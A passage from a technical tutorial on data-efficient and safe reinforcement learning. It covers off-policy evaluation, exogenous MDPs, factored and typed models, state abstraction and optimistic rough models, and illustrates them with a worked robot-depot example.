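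### Pooling records that share a probability

Knowing that different actions share the same unknown probabilities can greatly increase the number of useful records. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) adds this knowledge to SPIBB. The designer labels each transition with a formula, such as y or 1−y, without giving the value of y. The algorithm pools the records of all state-action pairs whose outcomes have the same formulas. If ten doors of the same make have 20 recorded pushes each, the algorithm treats each door as having 200.

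The method also removes some actions before using the data. As with ranges, it can remove an action if its best case is worse than what its state guarantees even in the worst case, but here the best and worst cases allow any possible outcome, however unlikely. In the original depot example, this rule removes neither route, because in the worst case the short route wrecks the robot and the door on the long route never opens.

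Engelen and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated problems, each with 1,024 random seeds. In a grid world and a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100. Removing actions in advance reduced it by a factor of up to about 100 in the two problems where it had any effect. They also tried a more exact way of finding removable actions, but one solver took six hours to decide about a single state-action pair and another had not finished after twelve hours.

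Pooling can also spread mistakes, because an error in the estimate of a shared probability affects every place that uses it. Some policies in the experiments were worse than the baseline for this reason. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the effect in rock-paper-scissors and kept most of the savings. But if the ten doors are not alike, no threshold helps, because more records only give a more precise estimate of an average that fits none of them.

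### Judging a policy from the log

Before using a new policy, an owner will want an estimate of its value, preferably from records that played no part in choosing it. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. Importance weighting does it without a model of the system. It multiplies the total reward of each recorded run by

[π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] · [π(a₂|s₂)/π_b(a₂|s₂)] · … · [π(a_H|s_H)/π_b(a_H|s_H)]

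and averages the results. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and π_b(a|s) is the same probability for the policy that made the log. Runs that the new policy would produce more often than the old one thus count for more. The estimate is right on average as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one may take.

Suppose the depot's operators chose "long" with probability 0.2, and did so for 20 of 100 jobs. To evaluate a policy that always chooses "long", each of those 20 jobs gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the other 80 get 0. If the average reward on those 20 jobs was 0.9, the estimate for the policy is 20·5·0.9/100 = 0.9. Pushing at the door doesn't change the weights, because the operators and the evaluated policy both always push there.

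When a run contains many real choices, the weights multiply. For example, the old policy might have chosen between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, while the new policy always takes the first. A run then gets a weight of 2^20, or 1,048,576, if all 20 actions match the new policy's, and 0 otherwise. The weights average 1, but their variance is about a million, and a log of 10,000 runs will probably contain no match. Jiang and Xie call this the "curse of horizon". Refinements that rescale the weights or combine them with a model reduce the variance, but it still grows exponentially with the number of choices.

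The problem is milder when the two policies are similar. If the old policy took the new policy's action 95 per cent of the time, 36 per cent of the 20-step runs would match the new policy completely, each with a weight of about 2.8. Importance weighting is therefore best suited to short runs and small changes in policy.

For longer runs, one can use the Markov assumption. If the system in the example has only one state, 100 runs contain about 1,000 records of each action, which is plenty to estimate what each action earns. A method that estimates a model or action values needs the log to cover the states and actions that the new policy visits, but not its entire action sequences. The coverage coefficient for the new policy is then 2 instead of a million. But such a method can give a wrong answer if the recorded state leaves out something that affects the future, whereas importance weighting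 doesn't rely on the Markov assumption.

### Practice in larger systems

A table of counts is useless when there are so many states that few appear in the log more than once. Practitioners then fit a function, often a neural network, that predicts action values from a description of the state. A common method repeats a regression in which the target is the observed reward plus the previous fit's discounted estimate of the next state's value.

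Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 proof that these repeated fits can diverge even with unlimited data and a family of functions that contains the correct answer. The family must also represent the target of every intermediate regression, a condition called Bellman completeness. Enlarging the family, the usual remedy for a poor fit, can break this condition and may make matters worse. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), nobody has established whether complete runs that cover one good policy are enough when the family contains the value function of every policy, though its author suspects that they are.

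The most established industrial use that Jiang and Xie describe is for single-step decisions, such as which item to show a visitor. Importance weighting works well there because there are no weights to multiply across steps, and companies often add a little randomness to their choices so that the log covers every option. This is a limited form of exploration, acceptable only where a bad choice does little harm. For longer problems, Engelen and colleagues report that most methods with an improvement guarantee still need a finite list of states, and that users commonly set the threshold by hand instead of using the size that the theory requires. A threshold set by hand is still a sensible precaution, but the theorem guarantees little about the resulting policy.

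### Signs of failure

The first warning sign is that a few records determine the result. For importance weighting, a standard measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each run. If one of 100 runs has a weight of 50 and the others have 0.5 each, the effective size is about 4, and removing the heavy run could change the estimate greatly. With a model, the corresponding check is to count the records for each state-action pair that the new policy visits. Scholl and colleagues found that one published algorithm sometimes chose actions with no records at all, and that forbidding such choices greatly improved its performance.

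Hidden causes of the logged choices are harder to detect. Suppose that 60 per cent of days are dry, that "short" wrecks 4 per cent of robots on dry days and 24 per cent on wet ones, and that the operators used it only on dry days but did not record the weather. The average risk across all days is 12 per cent, but a log of 200 short trips with eight wrecks would give an estimate of 0.04 for x, with an upper limit of about 0.07. Even a pessimistic learner would choose "short" for every job, expecting at least 0.93 and getting 0.88. More records collected in the same way would make it more confident without correcting the error.

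The owner can't detect this from a log that omits the weather, and so has to ask the operators how they decided. Adding the weather to the state makes the same records more useful. The pessimistic policy then takes "short" on dry days and "long" on wet days, when no short trips were recorded, and earns 0.938 on average.

The system may also have changed since the operators made the records. If the door opened on 100 of 200 pushes in the first half of the log and on 70 of 200 in the second, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 400 times. The owner should then rely on the later records, even though that leaves less data. A learner that pooled both halves would wrongly choose the long route, which at y = 0.35 is worth 0.869, less than the 0.88 of "short". Only fresh observations of the running system can reveal a change that happened after the last record.

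## Using known structure to need few trials or none

An owner can sometimes observe a risk without sending a robot into it. Suppose that falling rocks are the only danger on the depot's short route, and that a camera films the route every day whether or not a robot is there. Estimating x to within 0.05 still takes 738 observations, but the owner can get them from the recordings without wrecking any robots. This works because the owner knows where the randomness comes from. With other structural knowledge, such as knowing that all carpeted floors behave alike, the owner still needs some trials but has fewer probabilities to learn.

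### Randomness from outside

In an exogenous MDP, all the randomness comes from an outside process that the agent observes but can't influence. The state has two parts: an internal state u, such as the stock in a shop, and an outside input w, such as customer demand. After action a, the next input w′ arrives with a probability that depends only on w, and the internal state becomes

u′ = f(u, a, w′)

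The agent knows the function f and the reward function, but not the probabilities of w′. If a shop has u units in stock and orders a units, f gives its next stock level as max(u + a − w′, 0), where w′ is demand. Battery operators who trade at market prices and data centres that schedule incoming jobs face problems of the same form.

The agent can use one observation of w′ to calculate what every action would have led to. It can also replay a recorded sequence of inputs to calculate the reward any policy would have received. So its choice of action doesn't affect what it learns, and it has no reason to explore.

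Take a shop that buys an item for 3 and sells it for 5, and has to throw away whatever is left at closing time. Ordering one more unit costs 3 and brings in 5 if someone buys it. The q-th unit is therefore worth ordering as long as

5 · P(demand is at least q) > 3

that is, as long as demand reaches q on more than 60 per cent of days. The best order is the 40th percentile of demand. Suppose that demand on ten days was 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12, and that these ten values are equally likely in future:

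| Order | Average sales | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 7.0 | −1.0 |

The best order is 6, one less than the average demand of 7. A new shop that sees a demand of 12 on its first day will order 12 on the second, which loses money on average. But it also observes the second day's demand, whatever it ordered, so it soon corrects the mistake.

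### What greedy planning guarantees

A greedy agent always takes the action that looks best according to its current estimates. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, call learning in this way "pure exploitation" and measure it by regret, the total value lost compared with an optimal policy. After K runs, the regret is

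Σ over k from 1 to K of [ V\*(s₁) − V^π_k(s₁) ]

where π_k is the policy used in run k and s₁ is the starting state. If regret is linear in K, the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per run on average. If it is sublinear, the average loss per run shrinks towards zero.

For one-step problems such as the shop's, the greedy rule picks the action that would have earned the most so far. With A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the result of Liang and colleagues implies an expected loss of at most √(ln(A)/(2n)) after n observations. For n = 100, this bound is 0.11 with ten actions and 0.19 with a thousand. It grows slowly with the number of actions because each observation shows what every action would have earned.

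For longer problems, one could compare all policies on the recorded inputs, but there are too many. With three actions, five steps, five internal states and five outside inputs, the number of deterministic policies exceeds 10^59. A more practical method, called predict-then-optimize, works as follows:

1. Estimate the probabilities of the outside inputs from the observed frequencies.
2. Compute the best policy for the estimated model by dynamic programming.
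3. Follow that policy for one run, add the observed inputs to the data and repeat.

Liang and colleagues prove that its regret is on the order of H²W√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in a run, W is the number of possible outside inputs, and K is the number of runs. Quadrupling the number of runs therefore halves the bound on the average loss per run. The bound doesn't depend on the number of internal states or actions.

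The proof cannot rely on optimism. R-max and similar algorithms never underestimate the value of the best policy, so only errors along the path the agent takes matter. A greedy agent may underestimate the best policy and may never have followed it. Liang and colleagues therefore consider an imaginary run in which the optimal policy receives the same outside inputs as in the real run. Since the policy does not influence the inputs, the real data are just as informative about the imaginary run.

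W can be large. If demand has ten levels and depends on the last three days, there are 1,000 recent histories to distinguish. The bound is also loose. In the paper's small experiment, with H = 5, W = 5 and K = 250, the expression H²W√K is about 1,980, but no agent could lose more than 1,250. The greedy method did better than an optimistic version there, and a related method did so in a simulated storage problem. Both tests used synthetic problems in which the assumptions held.

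When stock levels are continuous, the agent can estimate values at selected levels and interpolate between them. Liang and colleagues prove a similar bound for this case if the approximation fits exactly. Otherwise the bound has an extra term proportional to K, so the loss per run may not disappear however much data the agent collects.

### When greedy planning fails

The same paper proves that if either the reward function or f is unknown, every greedy algorithm has linear regret in some problem. The depot without a camera shows why. Suppose x is really 0.05, so "short" is worth 0.95, and the owner knows that "long" is worth 0.905. The owner tries "short" on the first job and afterwards always chooses the route with the higher estimated value, replacing any wrecked robot. One wreck in the first ten trips raises the estimate of x to at least 0.1, which makes "short" look worse than "long".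 The estimate never changes after that because the owner never uses "short" again.

The chance of a wreck in the first ten trips is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. If a wreck happens, the owner loses 0.045 on every later job, so expected regret eventually grows by at least 0.018 per job. A camera on the route would keep recording, so the estimate would recover.

Liang and colleagues call the exogenous structure necessary for pure exploitation, but their proof shows only that greedy learning fails on some problems without it. They cite work on one-step decisions in which greedy learners succeed because the cases they meet are varied enough to make them try different actions.

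A shop can also lose the benefit of the structure if it doesn't see all the demand. Many shops record only sales, so they miss the customers who find an empty shelf. Suppose the shop in the example starts by ordering 4 and treats sales as if they were demand. It sells 4 on nine days out of ten and 3 on the other, so the 40th percentile of its sales is 4. It therefore keeps ordering 4 and loses 1.5 a day forever. The proof for greedy planning does not apply here, because it requires the agent to observe the outside input itself.

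A more careful shop would notice that it sells out on 90 per cent of days, well above the 60 per cent needed to justify the last unit, and would order more. When it orders 6, it sells out on 70 per cent of days, so the sixth unit is worthwhile, but it can't tell from these sales whether a seventh would be. To find out, it has to order 7 for a while, which lowers profit by 0.5 a day. By Hoeffding's bound, it takes 185 days to estimate the chance of selling the seventh unit to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, so this exploration costs about 92 in lost profit. The shop needn't test larger orders, because an eighth unit can't sell more often than a seventh. It could avoid the experiment by recording every request it couldn't meet.

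### Factored models

When the agent's own dynamics are unknown, structure can still reduce the number of trials. In a factored MDP, the state consists of several variables, and the next value of each depends on only a few of them, called its parents. Kearns and Koller, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, give the example of a robot whose next location may depend on its position, speed and orientation, but not on what it is carrying. The robot can then apply what it learns about moving with one load to all loads.

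Twenty variables with two values each make 2^20, or 1,048,576, states. The full transition table for one action has about a trillion entries. If each variable has three parents, it needs one probability for each of the eight combinations of its parents' values, so all twenty variables need 8 × 20 = 160 probabilities per action.

Every step also yields 20 observations, one for each variable. To estimate all 160 probabilities within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the agent needs 1,753 observations of each. If the eight combinations occurred equally often for every variable, about 14,000 steps would be enough, whereas visiting each state once would take over a million.

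An accuracy of 0.05 may not be enough, however, because the errors accumulate across variables. If each of the 20 variables never changes but the model gives each a 5 per cent chance of changing, the model predicts that the whole state stays the same only 36 per cent of the time. To allow for this, the proof by Kearns and Koller uses a number of observations per entry that grows with the fourth power of T²nv/ε, where T is the number of steps, n the number of variables and v the largest number of values of any variable. With T = 100, n = 20, v = 2, ε = 0.05 and rewards of at most 1, that power is about 4 × 10^27, which, like the bound for the original E3, is too large to help in setting a budget.

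Their algorithm is a version of E3 that keeps track of known table entries instead of known states. It can predict what will happen in a state it has never visited if it has seen each relevant combination of parent values often enough elsewhere. When an entry is unknown, the model gives the variable an extra value that the variable keeps forever, and no positive total reward is possible from then on. These extra values replace the single extra state of E3 and keep the model factored. The agent then plans as in E3.

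The designer has to supply the graph of parents and a planning method. Planning can be hard even when learning is easy, because 50 binary variables make about 10^15 states. Kearns and Koller assume an approximate planner is available and deal only with learning.

### Terrain types

A robot that crosses a room usually doesn't have to learn how its wheels behave at every spot. It may be enough to learn this once for each kind of floor. In *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues assume that the designer knows the type of each state and that, for each type and action,

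next state = current state + average displacement + random noise

The algorithm, called CORL, has to learn the average displacement and the spread of the noise. It follows R-max, but counts trials for each combination of type and action, so a trial on one patch of carpet counts for all carpet.

Brunskill and colleagues tested CORL on a small LEGO robot that had to cross an area of carpet and rocks set in wax. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right. The goal was near the boundary, and leaving the area ended the run with a penalty of 1. An overhead camera tracked the robot, and software identified the surface. CORL treated each combination of surface and action as known after four trials.

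Typing greatly reduces the number of trials needed. The researchers ran an earlier typed algorithm for comparison, dividing positions and orientations into 40 × 30 × 10 = 12,000 cells. Learning three actions separately in every cell, with four trials each, would take 144,000 trials. Two surfaces and three actions give only six combinations, so 24 trials are enough.

Over three runs, both typed algorithms eventually earned near-optimal reward consistently. CORL's computing time per episode stayed roughly constant, while the earlier algorithm's grew. A simple model of displacement can therefore be good enough for a real robot, but three runs on two surfaces are limited evidence. The researchers also chose the threshold of four by informal experimentation, so the robot's owner should count any trials used to choose it.

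The noise in an action's outcome can matter as much as the average. In a simulated drive to an airport, the highway was faster on average than the side streets but much less predictable. With 60 minutes left, CORL learned to take the highway because the side streets were too slow. With 70 minutes, it took the side streets, which always got it there in time. With 90 minutes, both routes were reliable, so it took the faster highway. CORL could not have made these distinctions with a model that recorded only average speeds.

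### Nearby states

Sometimes behaviour changes gradually and has no clear types, as when a skier's movement varies with the slope and the snow. In *Exploration in Metric State Spaces*, Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003) use a measure of distance between state-action pairs. They assume that m experiences within distance α of a pair are enough to predict that pair's outcome with a total error of at most α.

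Their algorithm, Metric-E3, treats a pair as known once it has m such experiences nearby. The amount of exploration then depends on the covering number N(α), which is roughly the number of neighbourhoods of radius α needed to cover the whole space. The agent meets at most m·N(α) unknown pairs. If planning is exact, the algorithm stops after at most

T·m·N(α)·ln(1/δ)/(ε − α(T+1)) + m·N(α)

actions, with a policy whose average reward over T steps is within ε + 2α(T+1) of the best.

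In one example, a robot with a camera needs only one look to predict the effect of its movements anywhere it can see. Two places count as close if there is a clear line of sight between them, and the covering number is the largest number of points in the building such that none is visible from another. With ten such points, T = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 30,000 actions, even though the robot's continuous position means there are infinitely many states.

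As with E3, the guarantee applies to the state in which the algorithm stops, so it does not protect the robot from traps. Similarity between states can also help the robot avoid traps, since experience in one state may show that a trial in a similar one is safe.

Algorithms that make stronger assumptions usually need less exploration. In a simulated navigation problem called PuddleWorld, CORL assumed, correctly, that each action had the same effect everywhere, and it averaged a reward of −19.9 per episode over the first 50 episodes. A method that assumed only that nearby states behave alike averaged about −130, and caught up over the next 50. The comparison overstates the value of CORL's assumption, though, because CORL was also given the reward function, which the other method had to learn.

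### Knowing what one knows

All of these algorithms must identify which of their predictions are reliable. Planning favours actions whose value is overestimated, as it does in offline learning, so good accuracy on past data isn't enough. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh formalised this requirement in 2008 in the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework.

A KWIK learner receives one input at a time, such as a state and an action. It must either make a prediction or return "I don't know", in which case it receives an observation to learn from. With probability at least 1−δ, all its predictions must be within ε of the truth, and the number of times it returns "I don't know" must stay below a polynomial bound.

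For example, suppose the distance a robot travels is c₀ + c₁·slope + c₂·load, with three unknown constants and no noise. If each input is written as the vector (1, slope, load), the learner can calculate the distance for any input that is a linear combination of inputs it has already observed. It therefore returns "I don't know" at most three times, however many slopes and loads there are.

An agent can explore with any KWIK learner by assuming the best possible value wherever the learner outputs "I don't know", as R-max does. The bound on the number of those outputs limits how often the agent has to explore. Brunskill and colleagues point out that CORL's model meets the KWIK requirement. A designer whose problem has a different kind of structure can first work out how many observations a KWIK learner would need, then use an existing method for exploration.

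### Grouping similar states

State abstraction goes further than types or distances, because the agent no longer distinguishes between the states in a group at all. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, allow two states in the same group only if, for every action, their rewards differ by at most η_R and their probabilities of moving to each group differ by at most η_T. If the designer knows the model and plans with the groups, the loss in value is at most

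2η_R/(1−γ) + 2γ·η_T·M·R_max/(1−γ)²

where M is the number of groups and R_max the largest reward.

Suppose the depot's door opens with probability 0.4 on humid days and 0.6 on dry ones, and the owner ignores the weather. The groups are the five original states, and both differences are 0.2. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the bound is 768, although no value at the depot exceeds 1. The actual loss is zero when x = 0.12, because "long" is the better route in either weather. The second term of the bound falls to 0.05 only if η_T is about 0.000013. So the bound is useful for groups of almost identical states, but for rougher groups the designer has to compare the policies directly.

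Learning with groups also has the problem that trials may not be independent. Suppose that humid and dry days are equally common and the weather lasts all day. The door's overall chance of opening is 0.5, but if the first push of the day fails, the day is more likely to be humid, and the chance for the next push falls to 0.48. If the owner makes all 738 pushes on one humid day, the estimate will be close to 0.4, an error of about 0.1 instead of the 0.05 that Hoeffding's bound allows for independent pushes.

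Even when states are not grouped, visits to the same state are not strictly independent, but the usual bounds still hold because the outcome has the same distribution on every visit. Starre and colleagues show that this argument fails when states are grouped, because the distribution then depends on which hidden state the agent is in, and that may depend on earlier events.

Starre and colleagues repair the argument with an inequality for martingales. The result of each push minus the true chance that the door would open in the state at that moment is zero on average, whatever happened earlier. This is enough for a bound like Hoeffding's. After 738 pushes, the estimate is within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, of the average chance over the days on which the pushes took place. If every push took place on a humid day, that average is 0.4. The owner has still learned a usable model, because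 the loss bound holds for any weighting of the states within a group. Starre and colleagues use this result to extend R-max's guarantee to agents that observe only the groups.

The groups must still consist of similar states. Kakade and colleagues describe how dividing a map into cells can fail. Where three cells meet at a corner, a robot moving towards the corner from one cell may end up in either of the other two, depending on exactly where it started. The starting cell alone doesn't determine the probability of reaching each one, however small the cells are.

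### How wrong structure shows

A wrong assumption about structure can leave a policy that works but could be much better. Brunskill and colleagues simulated a drive to work using speeds recorded by a fleet of 27 cars in the Boston area. CORL learned to reach work consistently even when it treated all roads as one type, so checking only whether the car arrived would not have revealed the problem. But its average reward over episodes 10 to 50 was 0.00 with one type, compared with 0.27 when it distinguished three.

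The errors are easier to find in individual predictions. A model with one road type predicts journeys that are too slow on fast roads and too fast on slow ones, however much data it has. The owner can split the records by anything the model ignores, such as road, weather or load, and test whether the outcomes differ. A variable that makes a difference should become a parent or define a new type. If the evidence is unclear, including an unnecessary parent is usually the safer mistake. In the example with 20 variables, giving each one a fourth parent raises the number of probabilities from 160 to 320, whereas leaving out a real parent causes an error that more data can't correct.

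Testing whether randomness really comes from outside may require some exploration. Empty shelves could drive customers away, so that today's order affects tomorrow's demand. The shop can't detect this from its records if it always orders 6, but it could toss a coin to choose between 5 and 7, at a cost of 0.5 a day. Suppose that over 200 days, demand was at least 7 on 60 of the 100 days after an order of 7, but on only 45 of the 100 days after an order of 5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 30 such experiments, so the shop should suspect that its orders influence demand and stop relying on greedy planning.

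## Starting from an optimistic rough model

R-max assumes that every untried action leads to the highest possible reward. A designer can often rule this out without knowing any probabilities, for instance because the goal is at least three steps away. An agent that starts from a rough model that includes this knowledge has fewer actions worth trying. It keeps the R-max guarantee as long as the model never underestimates the value of a state.

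### Admissible models

A rough model is admissible if, for every state s,

V̂(s) ≥ V\*(s)

where V̂ is the optimal value in the rough model. The term comes from heuristic search, in which a program such as A\* uses optimistic guesses of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *PAC-MDP Learning with Knowledge-based Admissible Models*, compare ordinary R-max to A\* with a guess of zero everywhere. Such a search works but has no sense of direction.

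Suppose the depot has ten unexplored detours, each taking at least three steps to reach G. A detour is then worth at most 0.95², or 0.9025. Once the robot has learned that "long" is worth 0.905, it has no reason to try any of them. Ordinary R-max values every untried detour at 1 or more, so with a threshold of 738 trials it would try the detours at least 7,380 times in total.

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, explain why optimism preserves the guarantee. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value follows a near-optimal policy on all but a bounded number of steps, with high probability, if it meets three conditions:

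- Its estimates never fall more than ε below the true optimal values.
- It predicts the value of its own policy accurately wherever it has enough data.
- It changes its estimates and meets unknown pairs only a bounded number of times.

An algorithm is called PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") if this number of steps is polynomial. Let U(s,a) be the initial optimistic value of a pair and V_max an upper limit on all these values. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound for R-max is

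V_max³ · S · |{(s,a) : U(s,a) ≥ V\*(s) − ε}| / (ε³(1−γ)³)

The set in the middle contains only the pairs that look good enough to compete with the best action, so the others do not count toward the bound. Knowing that a job at the depot can yield a reward only once lowers V_max from 20 to 1, which shrinks the bound by a factor of 8,000. If each action has at most a fixed number of possible next states, the factor S disappears.

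A more accurate U doesn't improve this bound if every state-action pair could still be near-optimal according to U. Delayed Q-learning stores one value per pair instead of a model. Its bound depends on the total amount by which U exceeds V\*, so any gain in accuracy improves it.

### Three kinds of rough model

The first of Grześ and Kudenko's models needs only the possible outcomes and their rewards. It replaces each action by several deterministic ones, one for each outcome, and lets the agent choose among them. This technique is called all-outcomes determinization. Its optimal values satisfy

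V̂(s) = max over a and possible s′ of [ r(s,a,s′) + γ·V̂(s′) ]

We can show that the rough model is admissible by running value iteration in both the real and the rough model, starting from zero. Suppose that after k sweeps every state's value is at least as high in the rough model as in the real one. In the next sweep, the real model averages over the outcomes of each action, while the rough model takes the best one. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the rough values are still at least as high after k+1 sweeps, and therefore also in the limit.

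A designer who is unsure whether a helpful outcome is possible should include it, since leaving it out could make the model too pessimistic. This is the opposite of the advice for finding a policy from the graph alone, because here the agent can try the action and correct the model if the outcome doesn't occur. But if the list of outcomes allows every action to lead anywhere, the model adds little to ordinary R-max.

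The second model needs only the intended outcome of each action. Under the free-space assumption, every action has its intended effect and no passage is blocked. In a maze, the agent plans as if the only walls are the ones it has already discovered.

For this model, Grześ and Kudenko also require that an action's intended outcome be either its most probable outcome or completely blocked. If it is blocked, every remaining outcome must be the most probable outcome of some other action. A robot that slips sideways in a maze usually meets this condition, because a deliberate sideways move would have taken it to the same place. The rough model therefore still includes a way to reach every place the robot might end up.

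Without the condition, the model can undervalue a good action. Suppose the depot has a ramp that is meant to lead to a closed yard. The ramp is blocked, and a robot that tries it always rolls through a side gate into G. Taking the ramp is worth 1, but the rough model values it at 0, so the robot never tries it and never discovers the mistake.

A designer may also know the largest outcome probability in the problem, which Grześ and Kudenko use to make the model less optimistic. One admissible way to do this is to use that limit as the upper bound on every outcome's probability in the best-case calculation for interval MDPs. Suppose the depot's owner knows that neither "short" nor a push at the door succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Then "short" is worth at most 0.9 and "long" at most 0.945. The robot tries "long" first, finds that it is worth about 0.905 and does not try "short".

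With one number, the robot avoids about 89 wrecks, but the margin is narrow. If the estimate of y came out below 0.474, "long" would look worse than 0.9 and the robot would switch to the short route. After 738 pushes, the chance of this is about 8 per cent.

*Optimising Learning with Transferable Prior Information* (Sunmola, 2012) lets users state more general constraints, such as limits on a transition probability or an ordering of several probabilities. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the models that satisfy the constraints and selects optimistic models from it to control exploration. In tests on grid worlds and a maintenance task, constraints and historical data could each improve learning.

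### Replacing the model pair by pair

The agent follows the same procedure as R-max, except that for any state-action pair it has tried fewer than m times, it uses the rough model's transitions instead of assuming the highest possible reward. Its model therefore combines estimates with optimistic assumptions. For example, the depot robot may have measured the door but still rely on the rough model for the short route. The agent never has to learn pairs that stay unattractive even under optimistic assumptions.

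Grześ and Kudenko tested the method in a simulated maze with 25 × 25 states, where each move succeeded with probability 0.8. They counted a state-action pair as known after five trials and averaged their results over ten runs. If the robot can move in four directions, the maze has 2,500 pairs, so learning all of them would take 12,500 trials.

They compared their models with reward shaping, another way of giving an agent prior knowledge. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), called a potential, that guesses how promising each state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

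γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum of these extra rewards over a run, all the terms cancel except the one for the starting state, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) adapted the idea to algorithms that learn a model. In the maze, the potentials came from the distance to the goal, measured either in a straight line or along the grid.

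The rough models were more efficient than shaping with equivalent knowledge. Grześ and Kudenko attribute this to shaping helping only with known actions. Shaping may indicate to an agent in a new cell that the cell to the east is closer to the goal, but the rough model also indicates which untried action leads east.

Shaping also needs a potential that is optimistic everywhere, which a designer may not be able to write down. In *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2009), the same two researchers used the free-space assumption to learn such a potential. They also compared their rough models with Bayesian Exploration Bonus, an algorithm that can encode the same knowledge in its prior beliefs but is not PAC-MDP.

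Wrong knowledge can remove these gains. Efthymiadis and Kudenko, in *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, point out that incorrect advice can lower total reward and slow learning, and they propose letting the agent revise it. One sign of an error in a rough model is that the agent earns clearly more, on average, than the maximum the model predicts. But this sign appears only if the agent takes the underrated action, and relying on the model makes that less likely.

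### Optimism tries the hazard first

At the depot, all-outcomes determinization lets the robot choose the successful outcome of every action. "Short" is then worth 1, and "long" is worth 0.95 because it takes one more step. The robot therefore tries the hazardous route first, and learning with a threshold of 738 trials wrecks about 89 robots, as many as ordinary R-max. Analysing the same list of outcomes as a graph rules out "short" before the first trip, so the robot takes "long" instead.

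Raising the penalty for a wreck doesn't help. Even with a penalty of 1,000, "short" has a value of 1 in the rough model, because the robot can choose the outcome without a wreck there. The penalty affects the plan only after the robot has made all m trials.

A lower threshold limits the damage but makes mistakes more likely. With five trials, as in the maze experiment, the robot has a 53 per cent chance of seeing no wreck. If it sees none, it estimates that "short" is worth 1. In the version of R-max that Strehl and colleagues analyse, the model uses only the first m observations of each pair, so the robot would keep this estimate and go on wrecking 12 per cent of the time.

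Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of efficient learning doesn't limit when an algorithm acts badly or how badly. The bound on trials is useful where each failure does a small, known amount of harm. Where one failure could be disastrous, the designer should first remove the dangerous actions, then apply the optimistic model to the rest.

### A list of candidate models

Sometimes a designer can list a few complete models and is confident that one of them is right. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for this case called MERL, short for Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning. It explores only while the remaining models disagree about value:

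1. Consider the policies that are optimal in at least one remaining model. Find the policy and the two models for which the predicted values differ most.
2. If the difference is more than ε/4, follow that policy for a fixed number of steps and record the discounted reward. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, this takes about 161 steps.
3. Compare the reward with both predictions. Discard a model if its errors over many such periods add up to more than chance would explain.
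4. If the difference is at most ε/4, take one step of the best policy for the first remaining model, then check again.

The models don't have to be MDPs, so what happens next may depend on the whole history. The agent may never be in the same situation twice and can't count transitions, so MERL tests predicted rewards instead.

In the earlier case, y = 0.5 and x is either 0.05 or 0.15, so the two models are the same for the long route but differ by 0.1 for the short one. An ordinary statistical test needs roughly 100 trips by the short route to tell them apart with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, compared with 738 trips to estimate an arbitrary x within 0.05. The 100 trips would wreck about 5 robots if x is 0.05 and about 15 if it is 0.15.

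With ε = 0.05, these trips are unnecessary, because "long" is never more than 0.045 below the best. MERL would still explore, since 0.1 is more than ε/4. The owner should therefore check whether one policy is already good enough in every model on the list before running MERL.

With N models, MERL acts suboptimally on at most N/(ε²(1−γ)³) steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Lattimore and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better for every possible list of models. The constants are again too large for the bound to help in planning how much to explore. With two models, γ = 0.95 and ε = δ = 0.05, the proof's limit on exploration is more than 10 trillion periods. Computing the policies can also take time exponential in the horizon.

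The bound grows with the number of models even when one observation could eliminate many of them. A list fine enough to cover every MDP with S states is exponentially long in S, whereas R-max needs only polynomially many steps. MERL therefore better suits a short list of distinct explanations, such as "the brakes are worn" and "the floor is wet".

An infinite family of models is also manageable if it can be covered by a finite number of groups whose models have similar values. If x may lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.30 and y is known, three groups are enough to put every model within 0.05 of the centre of its group. Lattimore and colleagues show that no finite bound exists for some larger families, including all environments that a computer program could simulate.

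MERL may not detect that the true model is missing from the list. Once only one model remains, MERL has no other model to compare it with, so it stops testing. The owner should keep comparing that model's predictions with the results of ordinary jobs.

### Settling for a weaker target

Kawaguchi (2016) argues in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* that PAC-MDP algorithms explore too much because they aim for near-optimality however long it takes. Researchers who test these algorithms often tune the parameters until performance is good, which invalidates the guarantee. He proposes a weaker target, controlled by a parameter h.

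The target is the value the agent would calculate if h more observations of each state-action pair brought its model as close as possible to the truth. With a large enough h, this value is close to the true optimum, and the usual guarantee applies. With a small h, the agent only has to do nearly as well as a slightly better-informed version of itself.

To reach the target, the agent imagines that the next h observations of every pair will all be the best possible outcome. After n real observations, it values an action at

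[ n · (average value of the observed outcomes) + h · (value of the best outcome) ] / (n + h)

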